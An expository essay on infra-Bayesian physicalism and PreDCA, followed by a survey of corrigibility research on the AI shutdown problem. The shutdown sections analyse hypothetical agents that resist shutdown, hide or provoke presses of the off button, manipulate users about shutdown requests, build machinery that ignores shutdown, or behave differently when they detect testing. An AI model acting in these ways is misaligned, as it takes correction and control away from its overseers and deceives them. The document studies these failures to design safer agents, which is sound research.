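Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism in November 2021 as a theory of agents that are part of the universe they reason about. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the outputs of programs, and the agent is one of those programs. To consider a different action, the agent supposes that its own program returns something else. This reasoning fails when an agent is too sure of what it will do, so Kosoy and Appel's agent assigns no definite probabilities to its own output.

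### Sets of distributions

Suppose we know only that a train's probability of being late is between 0.2 and 0.6. A Bayesian would settle on one figure. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps every distribution in the range and judges each option by its worst expected result across them. It would pay up to £2 for a ticket that returns £10 if the train is late, because the ticket's lowest expected value is 0.2 × £10. To sell the same ticket, it would ask for at least £6. Ogren (2025) explains in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that no distribution in the set counts as more likely than another. Uncertainty without probabilities is known as Knightian uncertainty.

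The main argument for using sets of distributions is that the world is more complicated than any agent in it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that an agent can't specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. A Bayesian agent therefore gives the truth a probability of zero, which Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". A set of distributions can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might require every second digit in a stream to be 0 and allow the others to be anything.

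The agent can still give ordinary prior probabilities to different hypotheses. The imprecision is inside each one.

### Why the hypotheses mention programs

AIXI and similar agents predict their own observations, so their theories treat their sensors as special. When pixels are the agent's basic vocabulary, the hypothesis "if every pixel of my camera goes black, the fine-structure constant doubles" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. Such an agent might become unsure about the laws of nature when someone covers its camera. In the vocabulary of physics, the same hypothesis has to describe the camera in terms of particles, so a prior that favours short hypotheses gives it very little weight.

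A purely physical hypothesis doesn't specify where in the universe the agent is. Kosoy and Appel locate the agent wherever the universe runs the agent's source code. Their hypotheses are therefore sets of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y gives the output of every program under consideration and x is the state of the physical world. Many values of y are mathematically impossible, but an agent that hasn't worked out 7 × 9 may consider one y in which the answer is 63 and another in which it is 42.

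### A lamp and a one-bit program

Suppose a universe contains only a lamp, and there is one program, which returns 0 or 1. If the program controls the lamp, the hypothesis allows two pairs of output and lamp state, (0, off) and (1, on). It includes every distribution over these pairs, so the output is completely uncertain. If a timer keeps the lamp on whatever the program returns, the allowed pairs are (0, on) and (1, on).

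We can tell in the first case that the universe runs the program, because the lamp would have been in a different state if the output had been different. The bridge transform turns this idea into a definition by adding a third item, α, the set of outputs compatible with the physical facts. If α contains only the actual output, the universe is running the program. If α is {0, 1}, nothing physical depends on the output and the program isn't running.

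A distribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform of a hypothesis if it meets two conditions:

1. In every triple with positive probability, α contains y.
2. Take any rule s that replaces each output with an output, such as "always 0". Change every y to s(y), delete the triples in which α doesn't contain the new output, and then ignore α. The original hypothesis must allow what remains.

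Suppose the program controls the lamp, and we try to use the triple (1, {0, 1}, on) to claim that the program isn't running. The rule "always 0" turns this triple into (0, on). The hypothesis doesn't allow that, so the claim fails and α has to be {1}. If the timer controls the lamp instead, the hypothesis allows (0, on) and the claim holds.

Whether a program is running can also be a matter of probability. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program returns 1, and 0.3 if it returns 0. We can describe this as a mixture in which the lamp ignores the program with probability 0.4 and copies its output with probability 0.6. Kosoy and Appel prove that in cases like this, the probability that the program isn't running is at most the overlap between the two distributions, which here is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

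The second condition removes triples without scaling up the rest, so the remaining probabilities may sum to less than 1. Kosoy and Appel call the result a contribution, and the missing probability counts as zero loss.

### Supposing a different output

An agent in this theory minimises a loss. For a policy π, it calculates

Loss(π) = max over θ of Σ θ(y, α, x) · ℓ(y, α),

where θ ranges over the distributions in the bridge transform, ℓ is the loss function, and the sum includes only the triples in which the agent's program behaves as π requires. This is how the theory defines an output counterfactual. The agent supposes that its program returned something else, deletes everything incompatible with that, and takes the worst case of what is left.

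The loss depends on y and α, not directly on the physical state, because different hypotheses may describe physics in different terms. The agent cares about which computations the universe runs. A selfish agent, for instance, cares about which histories of experience its own program receives as input.

To keep the example short, let the loss in the five-and-ten problem depend directly on the money, as 12 minus the number of dollars the agent receives. The hypothesis allows "five, paid 5" and "ten, paid 10" without assigning them probabilities, so it includes a distribution that is certain of the five and another that is certain of the ten. Taking the five has a loss of 7 and taking the ten has a loss of 2, so the agent takes the ten.

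Suppose the set is replaced with one distribution, in which the agent takes the ten with probability 0.9. The ten gets a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the five gets 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so the agent takes the five. If it had been certain of taking the ten, the five would have had no loss. Kosoy and Appel's counterfactuals degenerate in this way under ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, because an act the agent is sure it won't perform gets zero loss and so looks perfect. Dividing each loss by the probability of the act would correct the result when that probability is 0.9, but when the agent is certain of taking the ten, it would give zero divided by zero for the five, as in Jeffrey's theory.

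The bridge transform degenerates too. Suppose the timer keeps the lamp on and a single distribution gives each output a probability of ½. If the program weren't running, the rule "always 0" would move all the probability to (0, on), but the hypothesis allows that pair a probability of only ½. The program therefore counts as running even though it affects nothing. Kosoy concludes that an agent needs Knightian uncertainty about a program's output before it can sensibly ask whether the universe runs that program. It also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour before it can sensibly ask what another action would lead to.

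The supposition is about a program, so it applies wherever the universe runs that program. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both copies change their move together, so the agent cooperates. Taylor's proposal to imagine different source code left open whether a second copy should change as well. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, it does change if the hypothesis describes both machines as running the same code. If the opponent's code is similar but not the same, the hypothesis has to specify how the two programs are related.

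A policy covers every possible history of inputs, including false ones that somebody might feed to a simulated copy of the agent. Kosoy and Appel require the program to match the policy π only on real histories, meaning those for which the universe runs the program at every earlier stage. Without this restriction, the agent would be responsible for copies with false memories, and it couldn't learn, since learning requires trusting one's memory. Kosoy and Appel consider this definition tentative.

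### Whether this is choice under another name

The agent's uncertainty about its own output looks a lot like the freedom that a choice-free account is meant to do without. The agent treats each output as possible, although its code allows only one. Spohn's rule that a deliberating agent shouldn't assign probabilities to her own acts similarly leaves those acts open.

But Kosoy and Appel treat all programs alike. The agent can be uncertain about its own next move in the same way it can be uncertain about 7 × 9, which involves no choice. The openness is an exactly defined property of a set of distributions, and comparing losses is an ordinary calculation. The openness therefore replaces choice without being a primitive notion itself.

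It is less clear what justifies the agent's uncertainty about its own output. A program that can read its own code may be able to work out what it will return, and the theory gives sensible answers only if its hypotheses leave that open. The theory does have some protection, similar to the rule of playing chicken. If a hypothesis is certain that the agent will take the ten, the five has no loss under that hypothesis, so the agent is inclined to take the five, which would prove the hypothesis wrong. Suppose such a hypothesis has prior weight w, and the sensible hypothesis has the rest. The five then has a total loss of 7(1 − w), compared with 2 for the ten, so the agent wrongly takes the five only if w is more than 5/7. A prior that gives little weight to confident self-predictions is therefore safe in this example, but the designer has to supply it.

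The designer, or the prior, also has to supply the consequences. If a program has always taken the ten, its record fits both a hypothesis in which the five pays 5 and one in which the five pays 1,000. The simplicity prior will usually give more weight to the first, since a world in which the bill pays its face value is easier to describe. This is a reasonable basis for an output counterfactual, but it is an assumption about the world that the program's behaviour can't confirm. The account also still includes a list of options, which is the set of values the program could return.

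### Measuring how agent-like a program is

Kosoy and Appel's measure of agency compares a program with random alternatives. For a program G and a utility function U,

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy serves U at least as well as G does].

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as program G at satisfying utility function U, g(G | U) is 10 bits. PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for identifying a user's goals, uses g to infer a program's utility function. It gives each candidate U a weight proportional to 2^(g(G | U) − K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. A candidate therefore gets a high weight if G satisfies it unusually well and a short program can compute it.

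The subtraction is meant to exclude goals such as "do exactly what this program does", and whether it succeeds depends on how we draw the random policies. Suppose a 20-bit program makes 30 yes-or-no decisions. If all 2³⁰ policies are equally likely, only one in 2³⁰ matches the program exactly, so g is 30 for this copycat goal. Describing the goal takes about 20 bits, so it scores about 10. A genuine 12-bit goal that the program serves imperfectly, with g equal to 15, would score only 3. One commentator on PreDCA raised this problem for human brains. Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing policies from a simplicity prior instead. The program's own policy then has a probability of at least about 2⁻²⁰, so g can't be much above 20, and the copycat goal scores about zero.

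*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) gives a later version of the measure, based entirely on description length. The score is the length of the shortest policy that serves the goal U at least as well as the agent does, minus the combined length of U and the prior beliefs attributed to the agent. A reader objected that very capable planners might score badly, because "search for the plan that best serves U" is only slightly longer than U, which keeps the score low however good the plans are. Orseau and colleagues had the same problem when their mixture of all devices included planners. Kosoy accepts the objection and expects a realistic measure to count computing time as well as length.

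She also conjectured that, for an ideally rational agent with known prior beliefs, the policy would determine the utility function, apart from harmless rescaling. This is false as stated, because we can change the utility of everything that follows an action the agent never takes, for example by setting it to zero, and the same policy may still be optimal. The same problem arises with the lamp that never stays off in the dark, and a better measure of agency doesn't remove it.

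### PreDCA

PreDCA stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. An AI that follows it would find its users' goals in these steps:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, use the bridge transform to find which programs are running, and the agency measure to find which of them are agents.
2. Identify the AI's precursors. An agent H is a precursor if there is some policy such that, had H followed it, the AI's code would never have run.
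3. Discard any hypothesis with a malign precursor, such as a hostile being that runs the AI in a simulation.
4. Decide which of the remaining precursors are human, infer their utility functions, and pursue some combination of them.

For example, an engineer who could have left the AI switched off is a precursor, but a person born after the AI started is not, because nothing she does could have prevented it from running. The AI uses the goals its users had before it existed, so it has no incentive to replace their goals with easier ones.

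The second step is an output counterfactual about somebody else, which the theory has trouble handling. If a hypothesis implies that the engineer did switch the AI on, it contributes zero under the supposition that she didn't. To recognise her as a precursor, the AI would need to have Knightian uncertainty about whether she created it. Kosoy thinks an agent can safely assume such uncertainty about its own future actions but not about things in general. She suggests also consulting vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's decision open. That may work, but the designer would also have to decide how vague to make them.

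Kosoy later reworked the proposal as Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI infers what a person is trying to achieve and then does it better. She points out that the inference can be close to perfect only if the person is already close to optimal, which leaves the AI little to improve. She prefers to solve this by giving the AI more computing power than the person has. She also considers it a weakness that a sufficiently confident AI would defer to its users only as far as the inferred goals required.

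### Why more computation could never be bad

The most serious objection to the original theory is that it implies what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which an agent's loss can never increase when the universe runs more programs.

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. With the lamp on a timer, the definition allows the triple (1, {0, 1}, on), in which the program isn't running, but also (1, {1}, on), in which it is. Kosoy and Appel wanted this, because a closer look at the world might always reveal the program running somewhere on a smaller scale.

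Suppose the program is a detailed simulation of a person in agony, with a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent considers the worst case, in which the program is already running. The agent's loss is then 10 whether or not it builds a machine to run the simulation, so it has no reason to avoid building one. If the simulated person were happy, with a loss of 0 if the program runs and 10 if it doesn't, building the machine would reduce the worst-case loss from 10 to 0. The agent can act to bring about good computations but not to prevent bad ones.

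By the same reasoning, the destruction of everything the agent cares about is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than its own death, and Kosoy and Appel note that this gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Human preferences don't seem to work this way, since most people can imagine a life or a world that is worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel considered several replies, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong, and that we should accept the conclusion, but in 2021 they had no convincing answer.

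*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* attributes the problem to infra-Bayesianism itself. An agent that plans for the worst case acts as though a malevolent deity, Murphy, controlled whatever it is unsure about. Given some further assumptions that the post describes as reasonable, this worst-case planning implies monotonicity even without physicalism. If so, a repair to the bridge transform also has to avoid one of those assumptions.

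Ogren offers such a repair, called the conservative bridge transform. It starts from the distributions in which α is as large as possible, so a program counts as running only if the hypothesis requires it. With the lamp on a timer, the simulation of the person in agony doesn't count as running. The agent's loss is 0 if it leaves things alone and 10 if it builds the machine, so it now has a reason not to build it.

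The repair has a drawback, which Kosoy and Appel had noticed when they considered a similar shortcut in 2021. Suppose the timer has an indicator light that shows the program's output. The conservative transform implies that the program isn't running if we describe only the lamp, but that it is running if we also describe the indicator light. A more detailed description can thus contradict a less detailed one, whereas under the original transform it could only narrow the possibilities. Kosoy and Appel expected this to interfere with learning in some way. In a later note added to her 2023 overview, Kosoy nevertheless calls the problem of monotonicity solved in a "seemingly satisfactory" way.

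### Progress by 2026

Most published progress has been on infra-Bayesian learning, not physicalism. In April 2025 Appel and Kosoy published bounds on how much a learner can lose when its models give each decision a set of distributions instead of one. Researchers have also built a first small infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, which handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, and it chose the better option in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. These experiments test decisions made with sets of distributions, but they don't use the bridge transform.

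The physicalist framework is now called Formal Computational Realism, and the successor to PreDCA is called Computational Superimitation. In 2023 Kosoy described Computational Superimitation as informal. It specifies what an AI should optimise but does not give an algorithm for doing so. She also wrote that most of the work on the wider agenda was still to come. Kosoy now leads research at CORAL, an organisation that hopes to build an AI along these lines once the theory is much more developed.

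## The shutdown button: can corrigibility be stated without choice?

Kosoy and Appel noted that a selfish agent in their theory has a reason to resist shutdown. Most agents that maximise a utility function have one too, because they can do nothing more for their goal once they are switched off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a capable agent without this incentive.

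They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. At the least, it should tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also repair safety measures that break (or report the fault), and keep itself correctable as it modifies itself or builds other systems. For an agent with a shutdown button, they turn this into five requirements:

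- The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

### Why a maximiser steers the button

Suppose a robot gets a normal utility of about 10 if nobody presses its shutdown button, and c if it shuts down after a press. It can leave the button alone, or give up 1 unit of utility to make a press less or more likely.

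| First action | Chance of a press | Utility if no press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 10 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Hide the button | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke the programmers | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The robot hides the button if c is below 7.75 and provokes the programmers into pressing it if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that actions of this kind always have such thresholds. A designer could set c to 10, but that value may stop working if the robot's prospects change. For example, if its normal utilities rise to 20 and 19, it hides the button whenever c is below 17.75.

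A later theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley extends the result to any agent that prefers what it expects if the button is pressed to what it expects if it isn't, or the reverse. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this leaves out conditional preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would prefer a history in which it complied. Thorstad is right that the theorem needs a further premise before it supports fears of catastrophe. But his objection doesn't show that agents will care about people's wishes, and the designers' original worry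 was that they might not.

### Responding to a press and influencing one

We can work out from the robot's policy whether it would stop if the button were pressed (an input counterfactual), but not whether it influences the programmer's decision to press the button. Suppose the robot sends a cheerful progress report every morning, and the programmer rarely presses the button. The report influences her if she decides by reading it, but not if she decides by inspecting the work. The robot's policy is the same in both cases, so we would also need a model of the programmer to work out what she would have done without the report.

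*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes another failure on the input side, which it calls structural incorrigibility, in which a system that modifies itself loses the ability to learn from corrections, though it has no intention of resisting them. This definition concerns what the system would learn if someone corrected it, and it does not mention choice.

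In practice, nobody has the whole policy. Let A be a policy that stops after a press and B one that carries on, and suppose they act alike on every history without a press. The robot has now worked for 1,000 days and nobody has pressed the button. By Bayes' theorem,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)] = 1 × P(A) / P(B).

If an observer thought A four times as likely as B on the first day, she should think so on the last day too.

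Pressing the button once would rule out one of the two policies, but others would remain, such as stopping only when the person pressing it wears a tester's badge. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if policies can depend on signs of testing, no finite set of behavioural tests can identify which policy a system has. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that there are rival policies that agree on all the tests. Describing the robot as an agent might help us judge how likely those rivals are, which the theorem leaves open.

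### What prediction, compression and selection add

An observer who takes the intentional stance can attribute a goal to the robot and use it to predict how the robot will respond to a button press, even though the record contains no presses. The goal "stack boxes" suggests that the robot will ignore a press, while "do what the programmer asks" suggests that it will stop. Both goals fit the record equally well, so the observer has no reason yet to prefer either prediction.

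An observer who prefers shorter descriptions has a reason, although it may be a bad one, to favour the robot that ignores its button. "Stack boxes" is shorter than "stack boxes, but stop if someone presses the button." If the extra clause takes 10 bits and the record contains no presses, the clause doesn't help compress the record, and the observer should favour the shorter description by 1,024 to 1. Seeing the robot stop when the button is pressed would quickly reverse this preference. If the shorter description gives an unexplained stop a probability of 1/1,000, the first stop roughly cancels its advantage, and the second makes the odds about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the longer description. The initial odds also depend on the language of description, since "do what the programmer asks" might be shorter than either.

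Selection can provide evidence that the robot's own record lacks. If training included many presses and penalised systems that ignored them, a policy like B would probably not have survived. If training included no presses, we need an assumption about how the system generalises. Thorstad examines a model by the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in which a trained agent is equally likely to have any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, swapping the rewards of these two states turns any reward function that favours shutdown into an equally likely one that favours avoiding it. With nine such states, the probability of shutdown is at most about one in ten.

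Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal probabilities because a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. This is a good objection to the model, but it leaves open how a system trained without button presses would respond to its first one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's unproven argument that training which rewards deference plausibly makes corrigibility stable, but conjectures that agents with settled goals are the normal case.

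### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a robot has an incentive to keep its off switch. The robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can act without waiting for the human, propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. Being off has a utility of 0.

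Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows which case she is in, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot should wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human who knows the action's value is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

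A human who makes mistakes is less useful. If she makes the right decision with probability q in either case, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4,

which is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6. Now suppose the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 10q − 0.1, so the human has to be right more than 99% of the time. In this example, a robot inclined to act defers only if it expects the human to be right more often than it would be by going ahead.

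*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot certain of the utility defers only to a rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think deference is always desirable. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

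*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even when the human is perfectly rational, a robot with exactly the same payoffs sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown if she has limited information. For example, the robot may have seen evidence that would have changed her mind. *The Veto Variable* lists another exception, in which the robot can get the same information elsewhere. It may then disable the switch and get that information before deciding.

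Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it crucial that the human chooses according to her utility. They argue that if she were an ordinary part of the environment, she would allow the action with a fixed probability p, and deferring to her would be worth only 2p. But the result depends on a correlation between her decision and the action's value, not on her having a free choice. Deferring to a gauge that blocked every bad action and no good ones would also be worth 6. The game therefore needs the human's policy, which is a set of input counterfactuals about her.

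### Three machines in place of three options

As with the variants of mouse, the robot's options can be replaced with separate machines. Suppose a designer could build one machine that acts at once, a second that proposes its action and waits, and a third that switches itself off. Over many jobs, 60% of them good, the machines average 2, 6 and 0, respectively. Each figure now describes a machine instead of an option.

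We keep the ranking but lose the incentive to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to know whether a capable robot would leave its switch working, and the second machine does so only because its designer built it that way. We can add a fourth machine, which calculates the value of all three moves and makes the most valuable one. If the human is right 90% of the time and the machine is 60% sure that the action is good, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 2, so it waits. If new evidence makes it 99% sure, waiting is worth 8.9 and acting is worth 9.8, so it bypasses the human, while the second machine still waits.

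These two machines differ in what they would do if they received the new evidence, which is an input counterfactual. We can therefore describe an incentive to disable the switch without a primitive notion of choice, as long as we describe how the machine responds to changes in its beliefs as well as what it does now.

The comparison also assumes that the human behaves the same way whichever machine she has. If she checks proposals less carefully once she knows the machine will wait, the figure of 6 is too high. Someone also still has to pick a machine, so the account still involves a choice, though the designer now makes it.

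### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that behaves more like the second machine. Nayebi first proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a class of environments. In these environments, the agent can either shut down or permanently tamper with its reward, and the reward wrongly counts some catastrophes as good.

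His agent has five utilities instead, ranked by weight: waiting for the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The first gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off. In the off-switch example, suppose waiting has a weight of 100, the task has a weight of 1, and the other three utilities are the same for every move. Acting at once is worth −100 + 2 = −98. Waiting is worth at least 100 − 4 = 96, even if the human is wrong every time, so the agent always waits.

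The first utility depends only on what the agent does, so calculating it doesn't require estimating what waiting leads to. The fourth needs an unusual output counterfactual. It compares the world after each move with the world if the agent had done nothing, and doing nothing isn't one of the agent's available moves.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also separates shutdown from the task. Each act pairs a shutdown setting with a task action, and preferences about one must not depend on preferences about the other.

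An agent that always defers may still do harm. If the human is always wrong, the robot that waits averages −4, while the robot that acts at once averages 2, though it is not corrigible. Nayebi proves in general that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other, but his agent provides both if the human reliably stops harmful actions and shutdown is safe.

He also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program, we can build an agent that idles while the program runs and violates corrigibility if the program halts. A general test for corrigibility would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This difficulty remains even if the observer has the agent's complete code, whereas the earlier difficulty about two policies arose because she had only a record of behaviour. Checking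 is feasible over a fixed number of steps.

### Compensating the agent for a press

An older approach tries to make the agent indifferent to the button. The reference page *utility indifference* describes Stuart Armstrong's version as the first technical proposal for solving the shutdown problem. The idea is to pay the agent, after a press, whatever it would have expected to get without one. If U_N is the normal utility and U_S is the utility for shutting down properly, the agent gets U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) when someone does, where

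f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

and a is the agent's first action. The expected utility of the action is then E[U_N | no press; a], with or without a press. In the earlier table, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and the other two actions are worth 9, whatever the value of c. The payment adjusts as the robot's prospects change, which a fixed c could not do.

Soares and colleagues found two serious faults with this. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected payoff is 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. It acts as though arranging to be shut down after bad news would prevent the bad news.

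The other fault concerns machines that the agent builds. Suppose it can gain 1 unit by building heavy machinery that ignores shutdown commands, but doing so would lower U_S by 100 if someone pressed the button. The compensation offsets the loss of 100, so the agent is better off by 1 and builds the machinery.

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning, instead of conditional reasoning, might cure the first fault. Jessica Taylor's causal indifference takes this approach. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write its objective as

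E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

Setting the button from outside overrides the arm and leaves the coin fair, so the first term is 5 whether or not the agent builds the arm. Building the unstoppable machinery now gains 1 in the first term and loses 100 in the second, so the agent doesn't build it. Carey and Everitt point out that a weakness remains, because the agent has no incentive to keep the human properly informed, for example by telling her if the gauge she relies on is broken.

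Both methods require an output counterfactual for every first action, because the agent has to know what each action would lead to. They differ in whether they condition on the button press or set it. The agent also stops taking account of its influence on the button, though it may still have some.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) applies a similar idea to changes in an agent's goal. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates to the goal and one that rejects them. The method scores both by what the action would be worth if the agent rejected updates, then adds a small bonus for accepting. Suppose working normally is worth 10, and interfering with the update process before working is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.01, working normally and accepting updates gets the highest score, 10.01. The agent therefore always accepts updates, even though its scores depend on what would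 happen if it rejected them.

### Human control as a property of a finished policy

Carey and Everitt also define what it means for a human to be in control. As in a causal game, choice is primitive in their framework, but the definitions apply only once the policy is fixed. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 means that the system and any agents it has built are off.
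- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, it has a higher expected utility than letting the system continue.
- **Caution:** shutdown has an expected utility of at least 0, so the system hasn't made itself indispensable.

Obedience involves an intervention, but on the system's input. A weaker version requires only that the system never actually ignores a shutdown request, so a chatbot could meet it by talking every user out of making one. Under the intervention do(H = 0), the request is made anyway, and we can see whether the chatbot stops. We may not be able to determine this from its policy alone, because S also covers other agents it has built.

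Vigilance and caution need an output counterfactual, because they concern the utility of shutting down a system that may actually continue. But to judge vigilance, we only ask whether the human makes a request when she should. This avoids the most awkward counterfactual, which is what she would have requested if the system had behaved differently. As a result, the definition permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe a system that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. Letting it continue is better overall than shutting it down, so a vigilant human need not object.

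A shutdown instructable policy provably has an expected utility of at least 0 for the human. When shutdown would be better, she requests it and the system obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The policy therefore does at least as well as always shutting down, which has an expected utility of at least 0 by the caution condition.

A system could achieve the same result without obeying. For example, a chatbot could work out whether its user really wants to continue, manipulate her into requesting the opposite, and then do the opposite of what she requests. It would shut down exactly when it should, but it would fail her if she came to care only about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to doing at least as well as shutting down would, under every change in the user's values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant.

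Corrigibility, or at least something close to it, can be stated without choice. The definition still requires a causal model that covers the effects of shutdown, as well as the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who had that function could just build an agent to maximise it. Their conditions are therefore more useful as a target for other methods than as instructions for building a system.

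### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. His agents have preferences only between trajectories in which they run for the same length of time before shutdown. He defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. This definition uses the word "choose" but needs only input counterfactuals, here the probabilities of the agent's outputs when it faces a given pair of options.

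The missing preference is different from indifference. Someone indifferent between two ice creams will take the one that comes with a dollar, but Thornley's agent may still choose at random between a short run and a long one after one of them gets slightly better.

His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. It gives up one paperclip by resisting shutdown, but this makes a longer run more likely. The table shows the number of paperclips, with the probability of each run length in brackets.

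| Option | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (0.9) | 3 (0.1) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (0.1) | 2 (0.9) |

Allowing shutdown yields 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 1.8, so an ordinary maximiser resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so is better by one paperclip in both columns. Thornley proves that such an agent never resists if, for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every length and better for at least one. He expects this condition to hold almost always, because resistance uses time or energy that could have gone into making paperclips.

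The agent needs output counterfactuals for the entries in the table, but it ignores how its action changes the probabilities in brackets, so nobody has to define its influence on the button. The agent may still affect the button by accident. For example, it will build a paperclip factory on top of the button if that is the best site, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut the agent down.

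Looking at each length separately can also mislead the agent. Suppose that lasting two steps after resisting would be evidence that the agent is powerful, so it expects 10 paperclips in that case instead of 2. Resisting is now better in the second column and worse in the first, so the theorem no longer applies. Thornley's stronger rule, Neutrality+, adds up the utilities for the possible lengths without weighting them by probability. If a paperclip counts equally in both columns, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that lasting two steps after barely resisting would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would then put very little effort into resisting, which in his example raises its chance of a second step only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This is plausible, but it depends on what the agent takes as evidence, which the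 theorem does not constrain.

Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button made the run longer. The agents learned to randomise between short and long runs, no matter how many more coins a long run offered. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100.

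Thorstad compares this with someone who reasons that he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for evasion. Thornley had considered a similar comparison. He argues that such reasoning is a mistake for a person who would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, but that his agent has no corresponding preference between a short run and a long one. This defends the agent against the charge that it is irrational, but it doesn't help the user, who would rather have 100 coins than 1.

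## Inferring and designing a reward

Carey and Everitt's definition of human control takes the human's utility function as given, and the robot in the off-switch game is unsure what that function is. An obvious way to learn it is to watch what people do and infer their aims. A reward designer, by contrast, already has an aim and needs a reward that will make training produce suitable behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

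Given a reward, reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from a policy, or from records of someone following it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents rewards that would work in practice. Copying the behaviour would have been more direct, but they expected a reward to describe it much more briefly. A reward is also more useful than a copy if the machine has to do better than the person it learned from.

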